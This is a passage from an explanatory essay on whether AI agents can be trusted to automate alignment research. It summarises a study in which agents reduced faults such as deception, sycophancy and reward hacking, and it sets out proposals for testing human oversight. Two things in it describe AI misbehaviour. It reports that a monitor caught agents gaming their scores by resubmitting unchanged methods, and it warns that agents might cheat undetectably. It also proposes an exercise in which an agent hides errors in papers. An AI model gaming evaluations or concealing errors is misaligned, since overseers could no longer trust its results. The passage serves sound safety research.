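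Carlsmith acknowledges that people trust a colleague's research partly because they have reason to think the colleague is trying to get it right, and that they have less evidence of this for an AI. He also regards a safety case as partly conceptual, because someone must combine varied evidence into a single estimate of risk. Even if automated experiments go as well as he hopes, people would still face the problem of the ten studies.

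### What automated researchers have achieved

Agents have made fast progress on faults that someone can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each fault. They proposed ways to train a small model, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and used the results of three to five tests to choose what to try next. A separate check rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

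For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents worked with only one test, the improvement did not generalise. This fits the ten studies, since methods that satisfy several different tests are less likely to depend on a flaw in any one of them.

The team also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could learn from each score while the researchers had to submit ideas without testing them. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it was probably partly luck.

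In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had already received some alignment training. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more intent on reward might cheat in ways that are harder to detect. Citing Bowkis and colleagues, they also caution that their results may not extend to open-ended research that people can't easily supervise. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because tests could show whether a method worked.

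### Where the two sides still differ

These results partly address the worry about automated research. If there are several good tests for a fault, agents can reduce it without anyone judging their reasoning, which leaves people more time for questions that need judgement. People will probably keep reading the most important results for a while, so they may notice an error that many agents share and tell the agents to avoid it.

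Bowkis and colleagues' argument still applies to the tests, because they are stand-ins too. A fall in measured deception is evidence of safety only if the tests capture the kind of deception that would matter in a more powerful agent. Agents may eventually design the tests as well, and a flaw in a test would then affect all the research that relied on it. Readers who understand a report may still miss its errors if training has already removed the kinds they notice.

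Both sides expect agents to do well on measurable problems, and both say nobody has solved the hard, fuzzy ones. They disagree about how much depends on the fuzzy ones. Leike says decisions based on research taste take only a small fraction of his team's time. Bowkis and colleagues find that apparently crisp work is full of judgement calls, such as which behaviours a test should look for and how to present the results. Even a decision that takes very little time can determine an assessment, as the guess about the shared assumption did in the example.

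Researchers can study some of this without risking harm. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving non-experts questions that only experts can judge well, to see how much each oversight method helps. They also propose using finished research projects that are too recent to appear in an agent's training data. In a third proposal, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team looks for them with the help of AI. In its safety assessment, a company could use the share of errors that the second team missed, though this figure would cover only the kinds of error that the first team thought to hide.
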